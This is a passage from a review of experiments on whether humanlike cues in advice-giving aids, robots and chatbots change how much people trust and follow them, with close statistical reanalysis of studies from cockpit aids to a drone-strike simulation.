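When the app gave its advice, participants could agree, which ended the question, or disagree and choose from the full list of answers. They could also take a 30-second penalty to peek at the other answers before deciding. Pak and colleagues converted these actions into a four-point dependence score. Agreeing at once scored 4, peeking and then agreeing 3, peeking and then disagreeing 2, and disagreeing at once 1.

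| | Students, gears | Students, doctor | Older adults, gears | Older adults, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the app (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence score (1–4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Seconds per question | 42.9 | 26.8 | 78.3 | 76.0 |

The photograph raised the students' trust by almost a full point but did not raise the older adults'. Yet both groups depended more on the app with the doctor, which is another reason not to infer reliance from trust ratings. Across participants, trust ratings and dependence scores correlated at 0.35.

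Both versions of the app improved accuracy. Without it, students answered 49% of the questions correctly and older adults 54%. Adding the doctor's photograph raised accuracy by a further three percentage points in each age group, which was not statistically significant. For the students, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about nine. When Pak and colleagues analysed the age groups together, the photograph did not make answers significantly faster either, although they later describe faster answers as a benefit of it. Students answered 16 seconds faster with the photograph, and older adults about two seconds faster.

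The higher dependence scores do not establish that people accepted more wrong advice. The score combines acceptance with checking, so a participant who stopped peeking but still agreed with the app would go from 3 to 4 without changing a single answer. Pak and colleagues also did not report the score separately for the 20 questions on which the app was right and the 10 on which it was wrong, so any additional agreement may have gone mostly to right advice, mostly to wrong advice or to both equally.

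The accuracy figures do not settle whether the students accepted more advice across the board or became better at telling good advice from bad. If the whole rise in their score came from replacing immediate disagreement with immediate agreement, they would have accepted about ten more pieces of advice in every hundred. If they did so regardless of whether the advice was right, the difference between the app's accuracy (67%) and their own (49%) implies a gain of about two points. The observed gain was three. This fits a general increase in acceptance well, but given the margin of error it would also fit a modest improvement in discrimination, or no change in accuracy at all.

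The greater dependence in this experiment was not over-reliance either. The app was more accurate than either age group, so someone who could not tell its good advice from its bad would have done best to agree every time. People shown the doctor's photograph scored 65% and 66%, close to the 67% they would have scored by always agreeing. Pak and colleagues therefore present humanlike design as a possible remedy where people underuse a reasonably reliable aid.

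Unlike the gears, the photograph of a doctor also conveyed medical expertise as well as a human presence. Replacing the gears with a medical logo, or using a photograph of someone with no connection to medicine, would have helped to separate the two. Pak and colleagues speculate that the older adults may also have responded less to this woman, who was in her mid-twenties, than they would have to someone nearer their own age.

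The effect on dependence was about 0.8 standard deviations, more than four times the typical effect of a face on performance in the meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues. Only 15 people in each age group saw each version of the app. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a significant estimate from such a small sample is likely to be too large.

### Random advice from a robot

A much less reliable aid gives a better test of whether humanlike cues can do harm, and the one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave random advice. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered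 again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The researchers reminded them at the start that errors could kill children. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but participants reported taking it seriously.

The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was right, so its reliability was 50%, no better than chance. Because participants were right more than half the time on their own, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them, and they would have done best to ignore it.

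In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their judgement in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard its opinion to 53.8% after it disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates, 61.9% in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

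This is clear over-reliance, and participants were accepting wrong advice, an effect Pak and colleagues could not isolate. Participants were not entirely indiscriminate, though. The averages from the first experiment imply that they accepted about 53% of the robot's wrong corrections and 72% of its right ones, a d-prime of about 0.5. The averages from the second imply the opposite, with more wrong corrections accepted (70%) than right ones (62%). That conflicts with the statistical analysis by Holbrook and colleagues, who found in both experiments that people whose first answer was right were less likely to change it. It is therefore hard to say how well participants could tell right corrections from wrong ones, but they accepted more than half of the wrong ones in both experiments.

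In the first experiment, 66 people met a life-sized humanoid robot in the same room and 69 met a projection of one on a screen. Physical presence made no detectable difference to how often they reversed their judgements. Both robots had faces, gestures and varied speech, so this comparison tests whether embodiment contributed to the over-reliance, not whether humanlikeness in general did.

The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. The first had a humanoid body with facial expressions and gestures, and responded aloud to participants' choices with remarks such as "I don't agree". The second spoke in the same way but looked like an inert machine with a camera. The third looked like the second but displayed its judgements in a text box and did not respond to participants' choices.

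| Robot | Judgements reversed after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid body, responsive speech | 67.9% |
| Machine body, responsive speech | 68.9% |
| Machine body, text box | 65.1% |

The humanoid body added nothing to the effect of responsive speech, and if anything, people reversed their judgements slightly less often for the humanoid than for the talking machine. Responsive speech alone went with about four more reversals per hundred disagreements, and the full humanoid design with about three more than the text box.

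Holbrook and colleagues describe the effect of humanlike interaction as modest, and the evidence for it may be weaker than that suggests. Their significant result was an interaction between the type of robot and whether it agreed with the participant, so it also draws on the trials where the robot agreed and hardly anyone changed their answer. The difference in reversals after disagreement is harder to distinguish from chance. Each robot disagreed with its participants somewhat more than 800 times. Even if all of those decisions were independent, the 2.8-point difference between the humanoid and the text box would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. For decisions about whether to kill, the corresponding result was borderline for the humanoid and not significant for the talking machine.

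The experiment may also have understated the effect of humanlike cues, because the text-box robot, like the other two, explained the task aloud at the beginning. Participants rated its humanlikeness at 2.30 on a five-point scale, only slightly below the humanoid's 2.61. On the other hand, some of the effect of responsive speech could come from repetition, because a spoken "I don't agree" repeats the robot's disagreement as well as making the robot more sociable.

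The features the three robots shared seem to have mattered more than their differences. In a difficult task without feedback, participants rated their robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The more intelligent they thought the robot was, the more often they deferred to it. But they did not rate the humanoid (4.00) as significantly more intelligent than the text-box robot (3.97). Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether an agent's features suit the task, and that a face is of little use for classifying images. A humanoid might therefore have more influence in social tasks, such as judging another person's intentions.

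### Experiments that found no rise in reliance

One recent experiment, reported in Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), did include a social task. Participants in Japan made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of three AI systems. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read each system's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Each system was right in exactly 70% of cases, and participants' first answers were right in about 64%.

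The researchers showed 88 participants a panel of three systems with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. They compared this group with 89 people from an earlier part of the study who had seen the same kind of panel without these cues. They scored responses to right and wrong advice separately, counting participants as following the panel if they followed its majority.

| | Right advice accepted, plain panel | Right advice accepted, humanlike panel | Wrong advice accepted, plain panel | Wrong advice accepted, humanlike panel |
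|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| Reoffending | 43% | 46% | 32% | 26% |
| Dating | 48% | 55% | 42% | 44% |

These percentages cover only the cases where the panel contradicted the participant's first answer. None of the differences in acceptance or final accuracy was significant. A level shift would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice. That happened in the dating task, but in the other two tasks people accepted slightly less wrong advice from the humanlike panel. Averaged over the three tasks, acceptance of right advice rose by three percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice fell by three.

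The cues did affect some opinions. People with the humanlike panel felt more in control of their own decisions in the income task and found the advice more useful in the dating task. A separate check confirmed that people saw more personality, emotion and intention in the humanlike advisers. Failure to notice the cues therefore probably doesn't explain why they had no effect on reliance.

However, the groups were small, with about 30 people per task. Across all three tasks, the data are compatible with a rise of about seven points in acceptance of wrong advice, which is more than the older meta-analysis would predict. The researchers also recruited the two groups at different stages instead of assigning participants to the panels at random, so differences between the groups could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one. Tsuchiya and Baba's results are therefore good evidence against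 a large level shift but not against a small one.

The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues was far larger and included a behavioural measure of trust. After talking to the chatbot, people received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to it. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot then chose how much to return. The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. This null result is much more informative than one from a small study because, with about 600 users for each version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, slightly less than the typical effect on performance in the older studies of faces.

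Users of the most humanlike chatbot did send a quarter of a standard deviation more messages than users of the least humanlike one. People can evidently enjoy or prolong a conversation with a chatbot without becoming more willing to rely on it.

The points people sent, though, reflect whether they expected the chatbot to be generous or fair, not whether they would rely on its advice, because they knew it was trying to maximise its own points. Someone might doubt that a chatbot will return their money and still accept what it says about a train timetable. The earlier conversations were also about everyday matters such as food and included no wrong advice to catch. The result counts against the general claim that humanlike design makes people trusting, but it does not show how people treat a humanlike adviser that is wrong.

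### When more reliance helps and when it harms

Even if every humanlike cue slightly shifted people's overall reliance on an aid, the effect on accuracy would depend on whether the aid is more accurate than the person alone, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Relying more on the advice would have helped users in some of the experiments above and hurt them in others. The diabetes app was right 67% of the time and its users about half the time, so additional reliance was useful. The AI systems in the panel were only slightly more accurate than the people they advised. If participants had accepted one such system's contradicting advice ten percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by little more than half a percentage point. The robot in the drone simulation was less accurate than its users, so each additional time they changed a judgement to match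 the robot's, they were more likely to spoil a correct judgement than to fix a wrong one.

A small shift also does little harm on average. With the humanoid robot, people reversed about three more judgements per hundred disagreements than with the text-box robot. If they chose those judgements indiscriminately, they changed about two correct answers to wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer, a net loss of about one per hundred. They lost almost 24 correct answers per hundred disagreements by following the robots at all, so removing the humanoid's face and voice would have prevented very little of the damage. Holbrook and colleagues reply that even a modest effect deserves attention at scale when lives depend on the decisions. It does, but the same reasoning is a stronger argument for addressing people's readiness to follow any confident machine.

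People under-rely on advice often enough that a uniform increase in reliance would help in some settings. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people rejected most of the AI's correct advice. Of every 34 disagreements, the AI was right in 21 and wrong in 13. If a humanlike cue had made people accept ten percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong, they would have gained about 2.1 correct answers and lost about 1.3. The net benefit is modest because people would still have been poor at choosing which advice to accept.

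A general rise in reliance is riskier than these averages suggest, for three reasons. First, people who don't simply follow an aid can often check its advice, as a voter can with a deadline, rather than guess. In the diabetes experiment, people could check the alternatives by peeking, and some of the rise in dependence may have come from less checking. Participants lost little by this, because the app was fairly good and peeking was slow, but checking less could do more harm where an official answer is a minute away.

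Some mistakes are also worse than others, but accuracy counts them all equally. In the drone simulation, firing on civilians was worse than sparing an enemy. Participants seem to have taken this into account, since they were less willing to reverse a first judgement that the people in the image were civilians. A cue that raised overall accuracy could still do harm if it led to more of the serious mistakes.

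Finally, designers can rarely limit the extra reliance to advice that is reliable. A chatbot usually has the same name and friendly manner when it discusses candidates' policies as when it gives polling places, even if its accuracy differs greatly between the two. The people who respond most to its manner may also be the least able to notice the difference in accuracy. In the investment experiment by Reani and colleagues, people with little financial knowledge who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to trust its competence more and see less risk in its advice. Among people with more knowledge, those who found it more humanlike tended to see more risk. These are correlations with people's impressions of the chatbot, so they do not show that adding a face or a name would have the same effects. If the pattern is causal, however, a humanlike manner would raise reliance mainly among novices,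 who are the least protected against bad advice even though they could gain the most from good advice.

A humanlike cue might therefore be worth trying when people neglect an aid known to be accurate. But stating the aid's accuracy clearly seems the better first choice, because it gives people a reason to rely more on a good aid and less on a poor one, while a photograph of a doctor is equally reassuring on both.

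## Whether humanlike cues blunt the response to differences in reliability

If humanlike cues raise reliance on good and poor aids equally, people remain as sensitive to reliability as before. Since the early 2000s, several teams have varied humanlikeness and reliability in the same experiment to test whether the cues also blunt that sensitivity. None has clearly shown that the cues narrow the gap in reliance between good and poor aids, but most of the experiments were so small that they could have missed a large effect.

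### A polite aid in the cockpit

The often-repeated claim that good manners can make up for poor reliability comes from Parasuraman and Miller (2004), who had 16 people, some of them pilots, diagnose simulated aircraft engine faults with advice from an automated aid. The aid was either 80% or 60% reliable, and either polite or rude. People diagnosed faults better with the polite aid and trusted it more. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, recounts that people did nearly as well with the polite 60% aid as with the rude 80% aid.

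This near-match compares only two of the four aids, so it cannot show whether politeness blunted the response to reliability. Suppose people diagnose 50% of faults with the rude, unreliable aid, and 60% with either the polite, unreliable one or the rude, reliable one. With the polite, reliable aid they might diagnose 70%, if the benefits of politeness and reliability add up, or 60%, if reliability makes no difference once the aid is polite. Both cases fit the near-match, which shows only that politeness had about as large an effect, on average, as 20 points of reliability. Politeness also improved diagnosis with the reliable aid, so the second case is too extreme, but anything between the two remains possible.

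People may also have diagnosed more faults with the polite aid because it didn't repeatedly interrupt them as the rude one did, even if they followed no more of its advice. Interruptions can hurt performance whatever people think of the machine that causes them. In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) tested a wearable system for soldiers that measured mental workload with brain and heart sensors. When the wearer was overloaded, the system sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld device as text instead of playing them aloud. Overloaded users then did better on their main task, although they knew less about what was happening in their secondary tasks. The system gave them no advice, so trust in its advice can't explain the improvement.

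In Parasuraman and Miller's experiment, politeness roughly made up for the effect of low reliability on performance. But the polite aid was probably easier to work with, and its users may have been no worse at noticing its errors.

In a follow-up, *Could you be a little nicer?*, de Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) asked 14 people to send unmanned vehicles to rescue locations in a firefighting simulation. An assistant that was 80% or 60% reliable made recommendations in a friendly or a rude voice. In the preliminary results, people were more accurate when the voice was rude, the opposite of the earlier result. This fits the idea that the earlier benefit came from the lack of interruptions, though with only 14 people the difference may be due to chance.

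One result from de Visser and colleagues does resemble a harmful interaction. Participants answered questions during the task that tested how well they were keeping track of the situation, and they did worse with the friendly 60% aid than with any of the other three. Perhaps the pleasant voice led them to relax with an aid that needed watching. The result is worth trying to repeat in a larger sample, but it concerns awareness of the situation, not acceptance of advice.

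### Polite and rude feedback

Guyton ran a larger experiment, with usable data from 204 students. They had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map or, in a military version, the closest friendly and enemy units. An aid listed possible pairs and their distances, either unsorted or ranked from best to worst. Each student completed four blocks of 50 trials, two with an 80% reliable aid and two with a 60% reliable one. After each trial, half the students received polite feedback, with praise for right answers and apologies for wrong ones. The other half received curt confirmation when they were right and remarks such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" when they were not.

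Guyton found no significant interaction between the aid's manners and its reliability for either accuracy or trust. Students matched slightly more pairs correctly with the more reliable aid (67.2%) than with the less reliable one (64.8%). Rude feedback raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.9% in the taxi task but made no difference in the military version (65.6% with polite feedback and 65.3% with rude). Higher reliability also raised trust from 214 to 232 on a scale from 40 to 400, while manners hardly changed it.

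Students who received polite feedback were significantly more confident that they could do the task without the aid (66.7 against 62.8). Guyton treats this as greater trust in the aid, but it is confidence in oneself, which tends to reduce reliance. Students with the ranked list also said that they relied on the aid less when the feedback was polite (53 against 59.8). Both results suggest that the polite feedback made students more independent of the aid.

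The evidence for these effects is also weaker than it looks, because Guyton's tests appear to treat each student's four blocks as if they came from four different students. This exaggerates the evidence for differences between groups, such as polite against rude. If a student's scores in different blocks correlate at 0.3, the test statistic for the overall effect of manners on accuracy falls from 5.56 to about 2.9, short of the 3.9 needed for significance. Treating the blocks this way also makes real differences within students, such as between 80% and 60% reliability, harder to detect.

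The published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), adds that rude feedback could increase reliance on the aid, which improved performance in the most capable condition, where the aid ranked the options and was 80% reliable. One might read this as a sign of blunting, since it implies that the aid's accuracy mattered less to students who received polite feedback.

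However, an equal shift in reliance on both aids would produce the same pattern. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own, and rude feedback leads them to follow either aid on ten more decisions per hundred. They gain two correct answers per hundred with the aid that is right 80% of the time, and none with the aid that is right 60% of the time. The difference in performance between the aids grows, although the difference in reliance stays the same. An interaction in performance is therefore poor evidence of an interaction in reliance.

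The rude and polite feedback also differed in more than politeness. The rude feedback was often shorter, and it appeared in red with exclamation marks when a student was wrong. Guyton suggests that it may have kept students more alert. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they had little need to judge the aid by its manner.

### Handing images to a target detector

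Jensen et al. (2020) used a measure closer to reliance. In an online game of five rounds, people worked with an automated system that detected targets in images, and before each round they decided how many images to hand over to it. The system's messages were machinelike or humanlike and its reliability was low or high, with a different group of people for each of the four combinations. Because the researchers could calculate how many images a person should hand over to get the best score, they could measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly, without using trust ratings.

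People gave the poor system too many images and the good system too few. They responded less to reliability than the best policy would, but humanlikeness need not have caused this. People have reason to hedge towards the middle while they are still finding out how good a system is, and anyone who hedges will show the same pattern. Suppose the best policy is to give a good system all of 100 images and a poor system none. Someone who gives the good one 70 and the poor one 30 under-relies on the first and over-relies on the second, even though they are responding strongly to the difference between them.

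The communication style affected how humanlike and trustworthy people found the system, but it did not clearly change how many images they handed over. The experiment with the doctor's photograph had the opposite result, with the photograph changing behaviour without clearly changing ratings.

Averaging over the two systems could hide an effect of style on calibration. If humanlike messages led everyone to hand over ten more images, people with the good system would move closer to the best number and people with the poor system would move further from it, so the average distance might not change. A finding that humanlike messages have no effect on "appropriate trust" is informative only if researchers report it separately for each level of reliability.

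### Attractive agents with more human voices

In *Brains or Beauty*, Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017) varied the reliability and attractiveness of on-screen agents, and every participant worked with all four types of agent. Participants answered four sets of 15 multiple-choice general knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each question and a search engine on a second monitor. In each set, an agent with a face and a voice offered suggestions on six questions. A reliable agent was right on five of the six (83%) and an unreliable one on three (50%). Participants gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The researchers analysed data from 19 people.

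All the agents in the experiment had human faces, so it did not compare a humanlike agent with a machinelike one. But the attractive agents also had livelier voices, with changes in pitch, emphasis and rhythm, and a separate group of listeners rated these voices as more humanlike than the flat ones. Because the design can't separate these features, the effects below could come from attractive faces, attractive voices or humanlike voices.

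The table gives p-values, which are the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Outcome | Effect of reliability | Effect of attractiveness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 0.47 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| Rating of the agent's accuracy | 0.23 | below 0.001 | 0.41 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | below 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.047 |
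| Wrong suggestions accepted | below 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Time spent on questions with suggestions | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

People rated the attractive agents as more trustworthy and more accurate, but they gave nearly the same ratings to an agent that was right 83% of the time and one that was right half the time. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that attractiveness matters at least as much as reliability. That seems too strong, because participants could see at once whether a face was attractive but had little chance to notice reliability. Each heard at most six suggestions per set during a timed quiz, so the reliable agent made only two fewer errors than the unreliable one. With 50 suggestions per set, reliability might have mattered more than attractiveness. Guyton's students, who had 50 trials per block, did rate the more reliable aid as more trustworthy, even though the difference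 in reliability was smaller.

The ratings also show no blunting, but only because they hardly changed with reliability, which left no detectable response for a humanlike cue to weaken.

In the behavioural results, attractiveness strengthened the effect of reliability on people's acceptance of correct suggestions rather than blunting it, and this interaction was significant. People accepted clearly more correct suggestions from the reliable, attractive agent than from either unreliable agent, but the number they accepted from the reliable, neutral agent did not differ significantly from the number for either unreliable one. Yuksel and colleagues take this to mean that people ignore a reliable agent unless it is also attractive.

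A simpler explanation is that the researchers counted accepted suggestions instead of calculating the share accepted. The reliable agent offered five correct suggestions and the unreliable one three, so people would accept more from the reliable agent even if they treated the two identically. Suppose people accept 90% of correct suggestions from attractive agents and 75% from neutral ones, regardless of reliability. They would accept 4.5 from the attractive, reliable agent and 2.7 from the attractive, unreliable one, a gap of 1.8. For the neutral agents, the numbers would be 3.75 and 2.25, a gap of 1.5. The counts would show an interaction even though attractiveness raised acceptance by 15 percentage points at both levels of reliability. The p-value of 0.047 is also weak evidence because the researchers tested nine outcomes for an interaction.

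Attractiveness had practically no effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted, which is mildly reassuring because wrong suggestions are more relevant to the worry about humanlike cues. However, each person received only four wrong suggestions from attractive agents and four from neutral ones, or 76 of each across the sample. By a rough calculation, the data are still compatible with attractiveness raising the acceptance of wrong advice by about 15 percentage points. People could also check answers with the search engine, which many users of real aids do not do even when they can.

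Kulms and Kopp (2019) found a similar difference between ratings and behaviour. People worked repeatedly with a virtual adviser that varied in how humanlike it looked and how good its advice was. A more humanlike appearance raised their trust ratings without changing their behaviour, whereas better advice changed their behaviour without raising their ratings. If this pattern is general, studies that rely on questionnaires will tend to overstate the influence of appearance and understate that of accuracy.

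Appearance could blunt people's response to reliability even without an overall effect on behaviour. If a humanlike adviser led people to take ten percentage points more bad advice and ten points less good advice, its average effect would be zero, but people would be much less sensitive to quality. People's ratings do sometimes reflect an adviser's quality. In an experiment from the late 1990s, Van Mulken et al. varied an on-screen agent's expertise and whether it had a body. Expertise strongly affected how trustworthy people found the agent, while the body had only a marginal effect. This result may differ from that of Yuksel and colleagues because the studies differed in how easily people could see that one agent knew more than the other.

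### Human advisers in five media

The clearest response to reliability comes from an experiment in which the advisers were people. In *Rich Media, Poor Judgement?*, Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy recorded the same woman answering quiz questions before and after she had studied the answers. She was right 36% of the time before studying and 80% afterwards, when a few mistakes were added so that she did not seem artificially perfect. They presented the recordings as two different advisers, an expert and a non-expert. One adviser appeared as text only, and the other as video, an animated avatar, audio or text with a photograph.

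The 160 participants were paid according to how many of 30 very difficult questions they answered correctly, and they could consult only one of the two advisers on each question. The expert was the text adviser in half of the groups and the adviser in the richer medium in the other half. Crossing medium with expertise gave eight groups of 20 people.

Riegelsberger and colleagues first measured which adviser people consulted. People generally had a strong preference for the expert, but they also tended to prefer video and, less clearly, audio. They consulted the non-expert significantly less than half the time when she appeared as an avatar or with a photograph, but about as often as the expert giving advice in text when she appeared on video or in audio. Riegelsberger and colleagues conclude that the preference for video and audio made it harder for people to tell the advisers apart.

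The result may instead reflect a general preference for video, with no loss of sensitivity to expertise. Suppose that with no preference for any medium, people would consult an expert on 65% of questions and a non-expert on 35%. If video adds 15 percentage points, they will consult a video expert on 80% of questions and a video non-expert on 50%. The gap between expert and non-expert is still 30 points, even though the 50% rate alone could look like a failure to tell who the expert is. As this explanation predicts, people also consulted the expert on video more often than they consulted the text expert who competed with a non-expert on video.

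Even if a humanlike cue raises trust equally for reliable and unreliable advisers, it can lead people to worse advice when they choose between advisers. In this example, putting the non-expert on video would lead people to take 15 of every 100 questions to someone who is right 36% of the time instead of someone who is right 80% of the time, so they would get nearly seven fewer correct answers. If the expert were on video instead, the same preference would get them nearly seven more. A site that offers health advice on video and in text would therefore do better to put its best advice on video, if it can't offer everything in both formats.

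The medium mattered much less once participants had received advice. They followed the expert's advice far more often than the non-expert's, and Riegelsberger and colleagues found no significant effect of the medium on how often participants followed advice.

People could also tell some of the expert's right answers from her wrong ones in every medium, including plain text. The measure was the area under a curve that plots acceptance of correct advice against acceptance of incorrect advice. The area is 0.5 for someone who can't tell the two apart and 1 for someone who always can. For the expert, it was above 0.5 in all five media, with no significant differences between media. For the non-expert, people did no better than chance in any medium.

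Participants thought they could tell more easily whether the adviser was certain when they saw her on video or heard her, and they said they trusted the video adviser more. But neither video nor audio made them detectably better at accepting correct advice. Most of the useful information seems to have been in her words.

These advisers were not automated aids, and a recorded person reveals her uncertainty in ways that a synthetic voice may not. The avatar was the closest the experiment came to a humanlike machine. It blinked and moved its lips in time with the recording, and participants found it enjoyable. But they consulted the avatar expert less often than the experts in the other rich media, and one participant said that she "didn't seem real".

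### What a missing interaction is worth

Most of these experiments produced no significant interaction between humanlike cues and reliability, or none that bears directly on reliance. How strongly this counts against blunting depends on how large an interaction they could have missed, relative to the size of the response to reliability.

The table gives rough estimates based on the published results. The last column shows the largest change in the gap between the good and the poor adviser that would not be clearly distinguishable from zero. For Guyton's experiment, the range reflects different assumptions about how similar a student's scores were from block to block.

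| Experiment and outcome | Gap between good and poor adviser | Change in the gap that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Guyton, accuracy of decisions | 2.4 percentage points | about 3 to 4 points |
| Guyton, trust on a scale from 40 to 400 | 18 points | about 15 to 20 points |
| Riegelsberger and colleagues, advice followed | about 1.5 standard deviations | about 0.9 standard deviations |

In Guyton's experiment, polite feedback could have eliminated almost all of the response to reliability without producing a significant interaction. The sample of 204 students was reasonably large, but the two aids differed in reliability by only 20 points, and students had enough information of their own to do almost as well with the less reliable one. A larger difference between the aids would have helped more than a larger sample.

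Riegelsberger and colleagues had fewer people in each group, but their advisers differed by 44 points, and people responded strongly to that difference. Their experiment therefore makes it unlikely that video or an avatar leads people to follow a non-expert as readily as an expert. It can't rule out that one of these media halves the difference in how readily people follow the two.

So the failures to find an interaction between humanlike cues and reliability mostly reflect low power. They count against the most extreme version of the hypothesis, that people stop responding to accuracy once an adviser has a face and a voice. But they are compatible with a moderate loss of sensitivity, which would still matter for an aid that millions of people use. It would also be premature to conclude from Yuksel and colleagues' study that attractive or humanlike agents make people *more* sensitive to reliability.

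Experiments with language models have mostly varied one factor at a time. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy while keeping the assistant's manner the same, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did the reverse. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 US adults from four generations. It used the same cues as the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a spoken voice and the word "I". Such a comparison can't show whether a voice makes people less responsive to accuracy unless the answers also differ in accuracy.

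A crossed experiment with a sample of that size would have 1,530 people split evenly into four groups. If reliance had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about seven points in the gap between reliance on a good model and reliance on a poor one. If each person used both a good and a poor model in the same style, and their reliance on the two correlated at 0.5, the experiment could detect a drop of between three and four points with the same probability. That would be enough to settle whether a voice or a warm manner removes a sizeable part of a 20-point gap.

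The older experiments also suggest that people need to receive enough answers to notice the difference in reliability between the models. Six suggestions in a hurried quiz are probably too few. The experiments also suggest that researchers should report the shares of the right and wrong answers that people accept, because raw counts can create an interaction by themselves.

A language model instructed to be warmer may also hedge differently, explain more or make different mistakes, in which case researchers could not tell whether people were responding to its manner or its answers. Cohn and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 experiment by writing the answers in advance and changing only the voice and a few words. A crossed experiment could do the same with a fixed set of right and wrong answers, but it would lose the free conversation that makes these models seem human to many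 users.

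## Whether humanlike aids keep trust longer after errors

An aid's reliability can change during use, so users must decide how much a run of errors should count against it. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) reported that people's trust held up better when the adviser making the errors was more humanlike, an effect they called trust resilience. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) reject robot designers' common assumption that a lifelike manner protects a robot's reputation in the same way. Most experiments in the years between the two works found no clear resilience, though many were too small to rule it out.

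### Why people might forgive a humanlike aid

The argument that humanlike aids keep trust longer after errors starts from the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but other people to make mistakes. They would then expect mistakes from a machine that resembles a person, so its errors would surprise them less and reduce their trust less.

Trust in a humanlike adviser can fall less after errors even if people are no more forgiving of it. For example, a person might expect a computer to be right 95% of the time and a humanlike adviser 80% of the time, and give each expectation the weight of ten past cases. If both advisers then get five of their next ten answers wrong, the person's estimate falls to (9.5 + 5)/20, or 72.5%, for the computer and to (8 + 5)/20, or 65%, for the humanlike adviser. Trust in the computer has fallen by 22.5 points and trust in the humanlike adviser by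 only 15, although the person counted every error in the same way and still trusts the computer more. Forgiveness would be a better explanation if trust in the two advisers started equal and then fell less for the humanlike one, or if the humanlike one started behind and ended ahead.

The premise that people expect near-perfection from machines is also in dispute. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, describes a pattern in which people trust AI advisers less than human experts throughout. Trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way as the adviser gives correct recommendations. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, participants followed language models more often than human advisers. What people expect of a machine probably depends on the machine and the task. Where they already consider it the weaker adviser, making it resemble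 a person gives them no reason to expect less of it, so the argument that humanlike cues make trust more resilient doesn't apply.

The kind of error may matter as well. The "easy-error" hypothesis holds that people lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy. By this hypothesis, a chatbot would lose more trust by giving a registration deadline of 31 November, a date that does not exist, than by giving last year's deadline, a mistake that a busy clerk might make. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, Roesler and Onnasch (2020) predicted that people would forgive a humanlike robot for mistakes they could have made themselves, but would judge it more harshly than a plain robot for mistakes they could not understand.

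Trust that survives errors might also take time to develop. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Cohen, Demir and colleagues, reviews work suggesting that trust in another person begins with evidence of their reliability and gradually becomes more like faith. Trust in a machine tends to begin as faith and later depend on the machine's record. If people treat a humanlike aid as a person, its manner might help it keep their trust after an error once it has worked well for months, but help little in the first hour, which is about as long as many experiments last.

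### Why errors might cost a humanlike aid more

Humanlike cues could instead raise expectations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites evidence that a humanlike appearance can lead people to expect a lot of a machine, and that their trust then declines over time if its abilities fall short. But it also reports that "immediacy behaviours" (conduct that creates a sense of closeness, such as eye contact and nodding) consistently raise emotional trust and even compensate for low reliability.

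Another argument, from INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, is that people feel betrayed by someone who could have acted differently, but not by a tool that breaks. A name, a gender and a voice make an AI system seem more capable of choosing what it does. Users then blame the system itself for its failures, when they might otherwise have blamed its designer, and the failures hurt more. Because people dislike being betrayed, they may also be more reluctant to start trusting such a system.

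Feeling betrayed when an aid fails makes trust fall further after errors. But fear of betrayal lowers trust before any errors occur, which leaves less trust to lose and could make the fall measured in an experiment smaller. This argument is theoretical, drawn from how people trust each other, and the size of both effects in practice is unknown.

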